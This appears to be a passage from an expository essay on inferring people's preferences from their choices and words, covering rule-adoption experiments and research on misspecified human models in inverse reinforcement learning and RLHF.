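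Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone.

About 85 per cent of participants adopted any given rule. Adopting a rule made no detectable difference to whether they followed it. They broke rules they had adopted 30 per cent of the time and rules they hadn't adopted 24 per cent of the time. The researchers also included the opposite of each rule, to see whether people would adopt and obey any rule an experimenter offered. One of these opposite rules chooses B over A after the participant has chosen A from A, B and C. Only about 11 per cent of participants adopted the opposite rules. The researchers also ran an online version with 500 people, which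 covered only one of the sensible rules, independence, and its opposite. Independence implies that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

What people did when they saw a conflict, in per cent of conflicts:

| Rule they had adopted | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sensible rules, laboratory | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
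| Their opposites, laboratory | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence, online | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between their choices and a sensible rule, they usually decided that their choices had been wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck call these choices mistakes because the participants gave them up once they understood what they had done. In an interview with Caltech, Nielsen said economists now need to consider the principles people like and the mistakes they make, as well as what they choose.

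The online results make this harder to accept. Participants changed their choices to fit a deliberately bad rule as often as to fit a good one. Many may not have understood the rules, since those who did worse on comprehension questions were more likely to adopt the bad one. But if confused people also revise their choices, a revision alone doesn't show that someone has recognised a mistake. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were also about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the independence rule, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. If reflection always favoured the rule, the careful thinkers should have been more likely than the others to keep it.

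Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary decisions about investing for retirement. Some questions presented the same risks in two different ways, for example as a single lottery and as one lottery followed by another. If a student gave different answers, the researchers showed both answers together, asked whether it made sense for them to differ, and let the student change either, both or neither. They did the same with circular preferences. Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the process.

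Among those who came back, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible cases to 8.4 per cent, and circular preferences from 38.1 per cent to 5.3 per cent. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9 per cent of these, compared with 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because they were asked. They may still have guessed that the researchers wanted consistency. The estimated random error in their answers fell by 70 per cent, with no clear change in how much risk they would accept on average.

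Students resisted one principle, roughly that things that could have happened but didn't should make no difference to a choice. Someone who violates it might feel differently about a modest pension after narrowly missing a large one. Inconsistencies with this principle did not decline at all, however often the students reconsidered. This suggests that they weren't simply accepting every principle the researchers put to them. Economists who assumed that all such inconsistencies are errors would have overruled something these students apparently meant.

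The two experiments give considered judgement some support it lacked when nobody could say what a better-informed person would choose. They also limit Sugden's criticism, since many people who answer inconsistently settle on one answer when they see the inconsistency. It is less clear whether they discover that answer or make it up on the spot. A student whose preferences become consistent after she reconsiders may have remembered what she cares about, or she may have just picked an answer and stuck to it.

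Alice's choice of cake also differs greatly from the participants' choices between lotteries. Most participants hadn't noticed that their choices conflicted with a rule, so pointing it out gave them new information. Alice already knows that she says "toast" and eats cake. If an experimenter shows her the record, she will probably say again that toast is better and then keep eating cake. Her revision would be one more statement, made in front of someone whose good opinion she may want, and the observer would need a human model to interpret it.

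Some people consider a conflict between their words and their choices and keep both. In the laboratory, participants did this with more than a third of the conflicts over sensible rules. Some were probably tired, since in a version that charged $1 for choosing without a rule, the share rose from 33 per cent at the first opportunity to 65 per cent at the last. But tiredness can't fully explain every case. Later in Twain's novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him, and feels better at once. Then he remembers Jim's kindness to him on the river. He holds the letter for a minute, decides that he will go to hell, and tears it up. After reconsidering as carefully as he can, he still believes in the principle but won't act on it.

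## How does a wrong model of the person distort the inferred reward?

An observer who trusts what Alice eats over what she says, or the reverse, builds that decision into a model of her. If the decision is wrong, more data will correct only the kinds of error the model allows for, and may make other errors worse.

### Why more data can do harm

In the earlier example, Alice values toast at 2 and cake at 1, but feels an extra pull of 3 towards any cake she can see, so she eats cake at 88 per cent of her meals. An observer whose model leaves out temptation compares two candidates, "cake 2, toast 1" and "toast 2, cake 1", with $k$ at 1. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets the observer add the evidence from each meal instead of multiplying it. Each slice of cake adds 1 to the log odds that Alice prefers cake, and each plate of toast subtracts 1, so the average meal adds 0.88 − 0.12, or 0.76.

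After $n$ meals the total has drifted upwards by about $0.76n$, while noise typically moves it by only $0.65\sqrt{n}$ in either direction. At ten meals the drift is 7.6 and the noise about 2. At a hundred they are 76 and 6.5, and the odds in favour of the false conclusion are about $10^{33}$ to 1. The systematic error is part of the drift, so it grows faster than the noise as meals accumulate.

A weaker temptation does less harm. If the pull is 0.5, Alice eats cake at 38 per cent of her meals, and the average meal subtracts 0.24. The observer still concludes correctly that she prefers toast, but needs more meals to do so than if she felt no temptation. Once the pull exceeds 1, toast's original advantage, the observer concludes that she prefers cake. If the observer instead estimates the size of her preference, the error grows steadily with the pull that was left out, from 0.5 for a pull of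 0.5 to 3 for a pull of 3.

### Nine days of procrastination

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner with the wrong model of a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can wait or work, and working lowers her utility by 1. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, less a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day, while an algorithm tries to infer $R$ from her choices.

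The first human model assumes that Alice chooses optimally, apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. The second also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which makes today's effort weigh more than tomorrow's. Someone who chose optimally would write the paper at once or never, because waiting only adds to the penalty. After six days of waiting, the first model therefore gives a very high probability that $R$ is less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. The second model never gives this a high probability, because a hyperbolic discounter who cares a great deal might also put the work off.

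When Alice does the work on the ninth day, the first model's average estimate of $R$ only returns to slightly above where it started. A rough calculation shows why, by comparing a person who gets nothing from the task and chooses fairly reliably ($k = 5$) to a person so erratic that each day is a coin toss. Six days of waiting favour the first description by about 61 to 1, and eight days by 243 to 1. But the first person would work on the last day less than 1 per cent of the time, so when Alice works, the odds drop to about 3 to 1. The erratic description is now hard to dismiss, and since someone who chooses at random could place any value on the paper, the nine days of observations provide almost no information about $R$.

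The timing matters if a machine acts on what it infers. While Alice still has time to write the paper, an assistant using the first model would be confident that she doesn't care about it. If the assistant cleared the paper from her calendar on day six, she might never produce the evidence that the assistant was wrong.

### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Learning algorithms usually improve by predicting better, but a model with the wrong reward can predict behavior more accurately than a model with the right one. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and mispredicts two days, it gets only 98 right.

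A model that wrongly treats boring work as something the person values, rather than as a means to a goal, fails when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the model predicts that the person will carry on with the work, and a machine that used the model to be helpful might even find them more of it.

A model that includes the real mechanism behind someone's behaviour can still predict worse than one that leaves it out, because it gets the details wrong. Steinhardt and Evans make this point in response to the objection that real behaviour is rich enough to reveal a person's motive. For example, a student who wants to pass an exam studies differently from one who reads for pleasure, and a model that includes the exam should pick up the difference. They find the objection reasonable but not reassuring, because earlier language models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence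 of words predicted the next word better than those built on grammar, even though linguists had good reason to think that grammar matters.

Even perfect prediction of a person's behaviour would not establish what they value. Their other example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he will do across a huge range of real and imaginary situations. Yet few people would think a good assistant should offer him cigarettes at random moments. Caplan might reply that Bob does value smoking. Further predictions about Bob's behaviour could not settle that dispute, because both sides expect him to smoke.

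### Polite answers

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose an AI assistant asks Alice after each long reply whether it helped. She dislikes long replies, but out of politeness she says "yes" 80 per cent of the time. If she liked them, she would say "yes" 95 per cent of the time. The learner assumes that she is sincere and gives the true answer 90 per cent of the time, whether that is "yes" or "no".

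Out of ten answers, eight are "yes" and two are "no". The learner multiplies the odds that Alice likes long replies by 9 for each "yes" and divides them by 9 for each "no", which leaves $9^6$, or about 530,000 to 1. A learner who knew Alice's manners would multiply by only 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, for each "yes" and divide by 4 for each "no", which gives odds of 4 to 1 that she dislikes long replies. After a hundred answers in the same proportion, the second learner correctly concludes that she dislikes them, at odds of more than a million to 1, while the first wrongly concludes that she likes them, at about $10^{57}$ to 1.

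The first learner predicted about nine "yes" answers out of ten and got eight, which is too small a difference to reveal that its model of Alice is wrong. A hundred answers might reveal the error, but if the learner can also adjust its estimate of her sincerity, it will fit her answers perfectly by inferring that she likes long replies and tells the truth 80 per cent of the time.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to limit this kind of damage in the training of language models. Standard methods use one fixed $k$ for all the feedback. The paper proposes varying $k$ with the context, so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. In Alice's case, this would make the learner's conclusion less certain, but a smaller $k$ only weakens an answer and never reverses it. If the learner lowered $k$ equally for all her answers, eight "yes" answers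 would still outweigh two "no" answers. To avoid this, it would have to treat her "yes" as much weaker evidence than her "no".

Another approach is to change the person to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this by teaching people a particular model of how to compare two stretches of behaviour. One such model adds up the reward collected in each stretch, and another measures how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. People's answers were closer to the model they had learned than a control group's were. This reduces misspecification without requiring a better theory of human psychology. However, it helps only with feedback that people give on purpose, and learning to compare totals wouldn't stop Alice from being polite.

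### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which wrong models of the person mislead a learner with unlimited data. It uses two tests of whether an inferred reward function is good enough. The weaker test requires the best behaviour under the inferred reward function to also be best under the true one. The stricter test requires both functions to give the same ranking of every possible way of behaving.

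They apply the tests to the three human models that IRL algorithms use most, which are optimal choice, the Boltzmann rule and maximal causal entropy. The last assumes that people seek reward but also keep their behaviour as random as they can, which favours plans that still work if they make a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a traveller who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with connections she might miss.

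| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if the best action is still the most likely one and every action has some chance | A wrong $k$ only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann rule does well on the weaker test. It explains why a pull of 0.5 towards cake does no lasting harm but a pull of 3 does. At 0.5, Alice still chooses toast most often. A wrong $k$ is harmless even on the stricter test, because it scales all the inferred values by the same factor. Akrasia and habitual politeness are more dangerous, since they can lead a person to choose the worse option more often than the better one.

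None of the three models is robust to an error about how much the person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising, because researchers often pick a discount rate more or less arbitrarily. But both tests require an exact match, so a reward function that swapped two plans in an otherwise correct ranking of a million would fail the stricter one. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking, and left the question for later work.

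### How small errors can become large ones

Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means they rank all behaviour in the same order, and 1 means they rank it in the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the assumed discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, so in the worst case the inferred reward function is no better than one picked at random.

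Suppose Alice multiplies a reward by 0.9 if it comes one step later, but the learner assumes that she multiplies it by 0.8. She walks straight home, which is worth 1 to her, rather than through the park, which is worth 0. The learner might infer these values, but it might also infer that entering the park is worth −80 to her and leaving it one step later is worth 100. At the learner's rate, the later 100 is worth 80 now, so the two cancel and the park again seems to be worth 0. At Alice's rate, the park would be worth 90 − 80, or 10, and she would have walked through it.

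If the learner assumes 0.89, which is much closer to the truth, a penalty of 890 followed by a reward of 1,000 has the same effect. A smaller error in the discount rate requires larger rewards that cancel out. One possible defence is to rule out such reward functions in advance. If no reward can exceed 100, an assumed rate of 0.89 can misvalue the park by only 1, though that could still reverse a choice with less at stake. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions might help, but warn that they must not exclude the true reward function.

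A learner's errors about the effects of actions cause similar problems. In another of their examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, so an attempt to go right takes it right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both give 1 on average, so the agent behaves the same under either. A learner that watches this agent but believes the floor isn't slippery can't tell whether the agent likes going right or hates it. A learner can also infer the wrong reward by overlooking a person's false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A learner that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted a walk.

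Even small errors in measuring behaviour can distort the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann rule with $k$ at 1, Alice takes toast 50.25 per cent of the time if it is better for her by 0.01, and 49.75 per cent of the time if cake is better by 0.01. A mistake of half a percentage point therefore reverses the ranking. Little is at stake in this example, but Skalse and Abate prove that excluding reward functions that are close to zero everywhere doesn't solve the problem. A reward function of any size can contain a preference this faint if its large rewards cancel out, like those in the park.

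These are all worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. They don't show how often a learner would pick the strange park over the ordinary one. An algorithm that prefers simple explanations would probably pick the ordinary one.

Using a realistic discounting formula removes one error but leaves the reward uncertain. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of people who don't discount exponentially generally contains too little information to identify what would be best for them to do, even if the learner knows exactly how they discount. In the paper's example, someone who discounts hyperbolically and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind buys a gym membership, then goes home without working out. Someone who gets a reward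 of 1 from owning a membership and −1 from working out, with no later benefit from the exercise, would do the same. Only the first person might be grateful for a push to work out.

### When errors stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a worst case. For any model of the person that the learner assumes, and any finite record of behaviour, they can describe a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This works for any task with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. They make the person extremely likely to take the exact actions recorded, for reasons unrelated to the person's reward, and leave the rest of the behaviour unchanged. In one example, the probability of actions within a narrow band rises by a factor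 of a billion. They consider such people contrived and unlikely to exist.

They then prove a more hopeful result under two conditions. The first is that exactly one set of reward values fits the true process best. The second, strong log-concavity, means roughly that the probability of each action, as a function of the reward values, has a single well-defined peak. In effect, raising the reward for cake must never make someone who already prefers cake switch to toast. The bound is

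$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the average squared error in the reward, where $\theta^*$ is the true reward values and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred ones. On the right, $\pi^*$ is how the person actually behaves, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the model predicts someone with those true rewards would behave. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are, and the average is over the situations $s$ that the person actually meets. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the peak curves. Halving the average divergence halves the maximum squared error in the reward.

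The experiments in the same paper fit this. In simulated mazes, Hong and colleagues used artificial people who overestimated their control or overvalued nearby rewards. They also recorded ten volunteers flying a simulated lunar lander and used an algorithm to infer the landing pad's location from the flights. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed they were experts would put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the volunteers and mixed it into the assumed human model in growing proportions. As the model came closer to real behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank.

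This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Mixing in an imitation of the volunteers moves the model directly towards the truth, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another in place. The algorithm also had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. A 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many biases from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, it also found that misspecified models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that reducing the misspecification reduced them.

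### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The optimistic theorem, from Hong and colleagues, measures how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones, while the pessimistic theorem, from Skalse and Abate, is about whether the inferred rewards rank behaviour correctly. In the cake example, the error in the rewards grows smoothly with the temptation that the observer leaves out. But the recommended dish changes from toast to cake as soon as the temptation passes 1, so an observer who is wrong by only 1.1 points could bring Alice the wrong dish.

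The two papers also make different assumptions about ambiguity. The strange park was possible because two reward functions fitted Alice's walk equally well. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a single best fit, so that they can study misspecification separately from ambiguity. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and they call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which that condition fails. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions don't hold could make a disastrous inference without knowing it.

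The bound concerns the average over many possible records of behaviour, while the negative theorems concern the worst case. An average is a reasonable guide for a learner that suggests lunch to thousands of people, but less so for one that will make a single important and irreversible decision for Alice.

Newer work hasn't removed the tension. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups when it calls reward inference potentially "highly brittle". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a person who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer knows only that the person's choices will, in the long run, do as well as the best fixed strategy, it can infer the person's preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule, the error in the inferred reward has guaranteed bounds that depend on how often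 the person has been in each situation. But the paper adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which few beginners know.

### Options the person never considered

A simple mistake about an ordinary person's options can reverse the conclusions drawn about her preferences. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks a cheap pack in dull packaging and an expensive one in bright packaging with fewer peanuts. She notices only the bright one and buys it. A robot that thinks she compared both will conclude that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

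In simulations on small grids, the loss depended on how the robot's list of options differed from the person's. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's belief often didn't change enough to affect what it did. When both lists contain the best option, so the person would choose the same thing from either, the robot tends to be overconfident if its list is too short and underconfident if it is too long. If the robot and the person are equally likely to have either list in each pair, the gains and losses across pairs cancel exactly.

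The worst results came when the best option was only on the robot's list and the person also had options the robot didn't know about. The average loss was then 2.06, with a few very large losses accounting for much of that average, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything on the person's. Suppose a café has only burnt toast and burnt cake left, and Alice takes the toast. A robot that thinks her options were fresh, lightly browned and burnt toast concludes that she likes her toast burnt.

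Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers who are unsure should give the robot a long list of options. This makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts. There, the robot's list was already too long, and the robot needed to find out which packs the shopper had seen.

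## Can an algorithm learn a person's preferences and weaknesses together?

An observer may infer the wrong preference by leaving temptation out of the model of the human, or by assuming too much of it. The obvious remedy is to have an algorithm learn from Alice's behaviour both what she wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it, rather than assuming in advance how strongly temptation affects her.

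Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that infers a person's preferences and weaknesses together, and tested it on a small map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice sets out along the shortest route to the cafe, but it takes her past the second donut store, and she stops to eat there. She would have gone to the first branch, which is closer to where she started, if she had simply wanted a donut, and would have kept walking if she had simply wanted the cafe.

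Hyperbolic discounting can explain this. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to Alice, the cafe is worth 19, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to get there. At the start, the nearer donut store is three steps away and the cafe is six. The donut's discounted value is 10/4, or 2.5, and the cafe's is 19/7, or about 2.7, so she heads for the cafe. Three steps later, she is one step from the second donut store and three from the cafe. The donut's discounted value is now 5 and the cafe's is 4.75, so she goes to the donut store instead. She would do the same if the cafe were worth anything between 17.5 and 20. Below that range she would go straight to the nearer donut store, and above it she would walk past the second one. An observer who knows how she discounts can therefore infer from a day when she ate donuts that she likes the cafe better.

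The algorithm doesn't know how she discounts, so it has to infer that too. It describes each possible Alice by five things: the utilities $U$ she gets from each restaurant, her beliefs $b$ about which ones are open, her type $y$, the steepness $h$ of her discounting, and the reliability $k$ with which she picks the better move. Her type says whether she discounts at all and, if so, whether she foresees her own changes of mind. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be delightful at first and disappointing afterwards. Bayes' rule then gives

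$$P(U,b,y,h,k \mid \text{route}) \propto P(\text{route} \mid U,b,y,h,k)\;P(U,b,y,h,k)$$

The algorithm goes through a grid of combinations of these five things. For each combination, it simulates how such a person would plan, applies the Boltzmann rule to every move, and multiplies the probabilities of the moves Alice made. It weights the result by a prior that treats all values within set limits as equally likely. To find the probability that she prefers the cafe, it adds the probabilities of all the combinations in which the cafe is worth more to her, whatever weaknesses they include.

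When Alice's route ends at the second donut store, the algorithm infers that she either chooses very erratically or fails to foresee temptation. On another trip, she takes a long detour to the cafe, avoiding the second donut store. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The algorithm keeps both explanations and links her possible beliefs to her possible preferences, so that if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles.

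Evans and colleagues then gave the algorithm three trips. Alice ate donuts on two of them and took the detour to the cafe on the other. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, even though she ate donuts more often. That is close to even odds, but it rises if the prior makes very erratic behaviour less likely. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts and had to treat the cafe trip as noise, which made its predictions of her later choices vague.

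### Comparing the algorithm with human judges

The researchers had invented Alice's trips, so they had no real person's preferences to check the algorithm against. Instead they compared its conclusions with those of human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, showed them two earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the cafe, and asked them to rate four explanations of a new trip. The judges rated giving in to temptation highest when the walker ended up with donuts, and avoiding temptation highest when the walker took the detour.

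Another 71 people saw one of the two trips without any background and wrote their own explanations. For each trip, the algorithm and the judges agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation. Both favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation. Temptation explains these routes only if the utilities lie within a narrow range, like the 17.5 to 20 range above, so without other evidence it is less likely.

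Finally, 50 people saw the three trips together, and 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. But if people had only counted meals, most would have said donuts.

These results suggest that the algorithm's explanations of behaviour are similar to people's, but they don't show that either are right about what a walker wants. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

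### Three explanations for one slice of cake

The algorithm considered only a few kinds of weakness. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without this restriction. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, the process, with all its biases, that turns the reward function into behaviour. A pair fits the person if $p(R)$ is what they do. To rule out a shortage of data as the source of the problem, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

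Suppose Alice can choose cake or toast and always takes cake. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for toast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Completely indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |

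All three predict Alice's behaviour perfectly. But someone who wants to please her should bring cake if the first is true and toast if the third is true, and need not bring either if the second is true. Every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because the observer can always combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and takes cake. Watching her choose between soup and salad as well would not help, since the observer can extend each planner to fit the new choice in the same way.

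The grounds for rejecting the idea that Alice is perfectly anti-rational, which nobody would seriously suggest, must come from something other than her behaviour. Her behaviour also can't settle the more realistic question of whether she loves cake or is weak-willed.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly things could go for an observer who acts on her behalf without knowing her reward function. Regret is the difference between the reward she could have had and the reward she gets. They apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any way of acting $\pi$,

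$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever the observer does, some possible reward function makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. If the observer always brings cake, and Alice values cake at −1 and toast at 1, the regret is 2, which is the maximum. Always bringing toast is equally risky, because Alice's values could be the reverse. If the observer tosses a coin each time, the average regret is never more than 1, and by the theorem no plan can guarantee less.

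### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One way to make this preference exact is to measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior then halves an explanation's probability for every extra binary digit in that program.

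Armstrong and Mindermann give a two-part argument that this doesn't help. The first part is that the absurd pairs are short. Any pair that fits Alice contains enough information to generate her behaviour. Given the shortest program for that behaviour, a programmer needs only a few more lines to write "ignore the rewards and do this", or "give a reward of 1 for doing this, and maximise reward". These pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair that fits her. The programmer can also put a minus sign in front of both halves of the true pair, which describes a person who wants the exact opposite of what Alice wants and always fails to get it.

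If the two minus signs add three binary digits to the program, the simplicity prior still favours the true pair over the reversed pair by 8 to 1. But program length depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation is minimising rather than maximising, the reversed pair might be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could even design a language in which the true pair is the single digit 0 and all others are enormously long. In most of science, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually outweigh any fixed difference in length. Here, all the pairs predict the same behaviour, so the data never favour one over another.

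The second part of the argument is that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how much of each habit is a mistake. For example, people who have just been reminded of the last digits of their social security number will pay more for goods if those digits are high. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to include how far each bid is from what the chocolate is worth to the bidder, which a program that only reproduces the bids can leave out.

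This part is less convincing, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour. Physicists could describe every recorded event with a "law" stating that those events happen, yet most expect the simplest theory to be close to the true one. Similarly, the shortest program for Alice's behaviour may contain her goals and her ways of pursuing them, which would make the absurd pairs slightly longer than the true one. However, this idea would not deal with the minus signs, and it assumes that a brain divides neatly into a part that wants things and a part that plans.

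Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do any better. Penalizing slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because ignoring the rewards takes no extra time. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the absurd pairs described so far, but a programmer could still meet that requirement by using one absurd pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

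### Adding what she says

Alice can't settle the matter by saying what she wants, because speech is also behavior that a planner produces. Suppose she says "toast" and eats cake. Three pairs of planner and reward fit: she wants toast but gives in to cake (akrasia), she wants cake but misreports it, or her reward is for saying "toast" while eating cake, and she pursues it perfectly. If the observer asks her which of these is right, each planner can account for her answer as well.

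The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the same point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. He thinks that finding out what the person wants is an open problem even then. Even a perfectly accurate model of the person only lets a machine copy them, mistakes included. To serve them better than they serve themselves, the machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour not to copy.

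Alice's words become useful once the observer assumes something about them. One short assumption is that what she says in private usually matches what she wants. If she says in private that she loves cake, this assumption makes the anti-rational pair very unlikely. The assumption can still be wrong in particular cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and in which arguments led some participants to reverse their view of which choice was rational.

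### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, because they define which behaviour counts as a mistake and can't be established by observation alone. Evans and colleagues had already made several. Their algorithm ruled out anti-rational people. It also treated Alice's preference as what each restaurant is worth to her before discounting. Someone like Caplan could accept all its predictions and still say that a person who turns off for a donut wants the donut. The probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe assumes that this kind of discounting is a weakness.

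People routinely judge that others have acted irrationally, and they often agree with one another. The impossibility result applies to them as much as to a machine, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. If researchers could write those assumptions down, an algorithm could use them. But the agreement has limits, since one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians systematically differed in how they explained the same behaviour. An algorithm trained on one group's judgements would learn that group's view of what counts as a mistake.

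Another possible source is the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This check would work only if the names in the code meant what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such labels.

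Crude assumptions may be enough in simple settings. Christiano thinks an algorithm can infer people's goals well when they behave almost rationally and make simple errors, as when driving from one place to another. He doubts that this would work for people designing a city or running a company.

### Learning the planner from data

An observer who knows what someone is trying to do in a few tasks can use those tasks to learn how the person tends to go wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated people who walked around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares held rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others discounted future rewards hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how likely they were to slip. The study also included a noisy version of each.

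Their first method used 7,000 grids with known rewards. A neural network learned to imitate how the person planned on those grids, and the algorithm then searched for rewards that would explain the person's behaviour on 1,000 new grids. The second method had no known rewards and assumed the person was close to rational. The researchers therefore first trained the network to plan perfectly, then let it adjust its planning and its estimate of the rewards together. Both methods also assumed a person plans the same way on every grid.

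The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. Averaged over all the simulated people, the first method reached 90 per cent of the maximum and the second 86 per cent. Learning the biases helped, since the same kind of network reached only 80 per cent when it treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational and 67 per cent when it treated everyone as perfectly rational.

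When the people being watched planned perfectly, removing the assumption of near-rationality from the second method raised the share of their moves it predicted on grids with rearranged walls from 64 to 72 per cent. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, at less than 3 per cent of the maximum. This is the impossibility result in practice, since the network found a combination of planner and rewards that predicted behaviour better but revealed almost nothing about what the person wanted.

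When the researchers replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the algorithm reached 98 per cent of the maximum reward for the same people but predicted only 26 per cent of their moves. Often several moves were equally good, so an algorithm could infer the goal correctly and still predict the wrong move.

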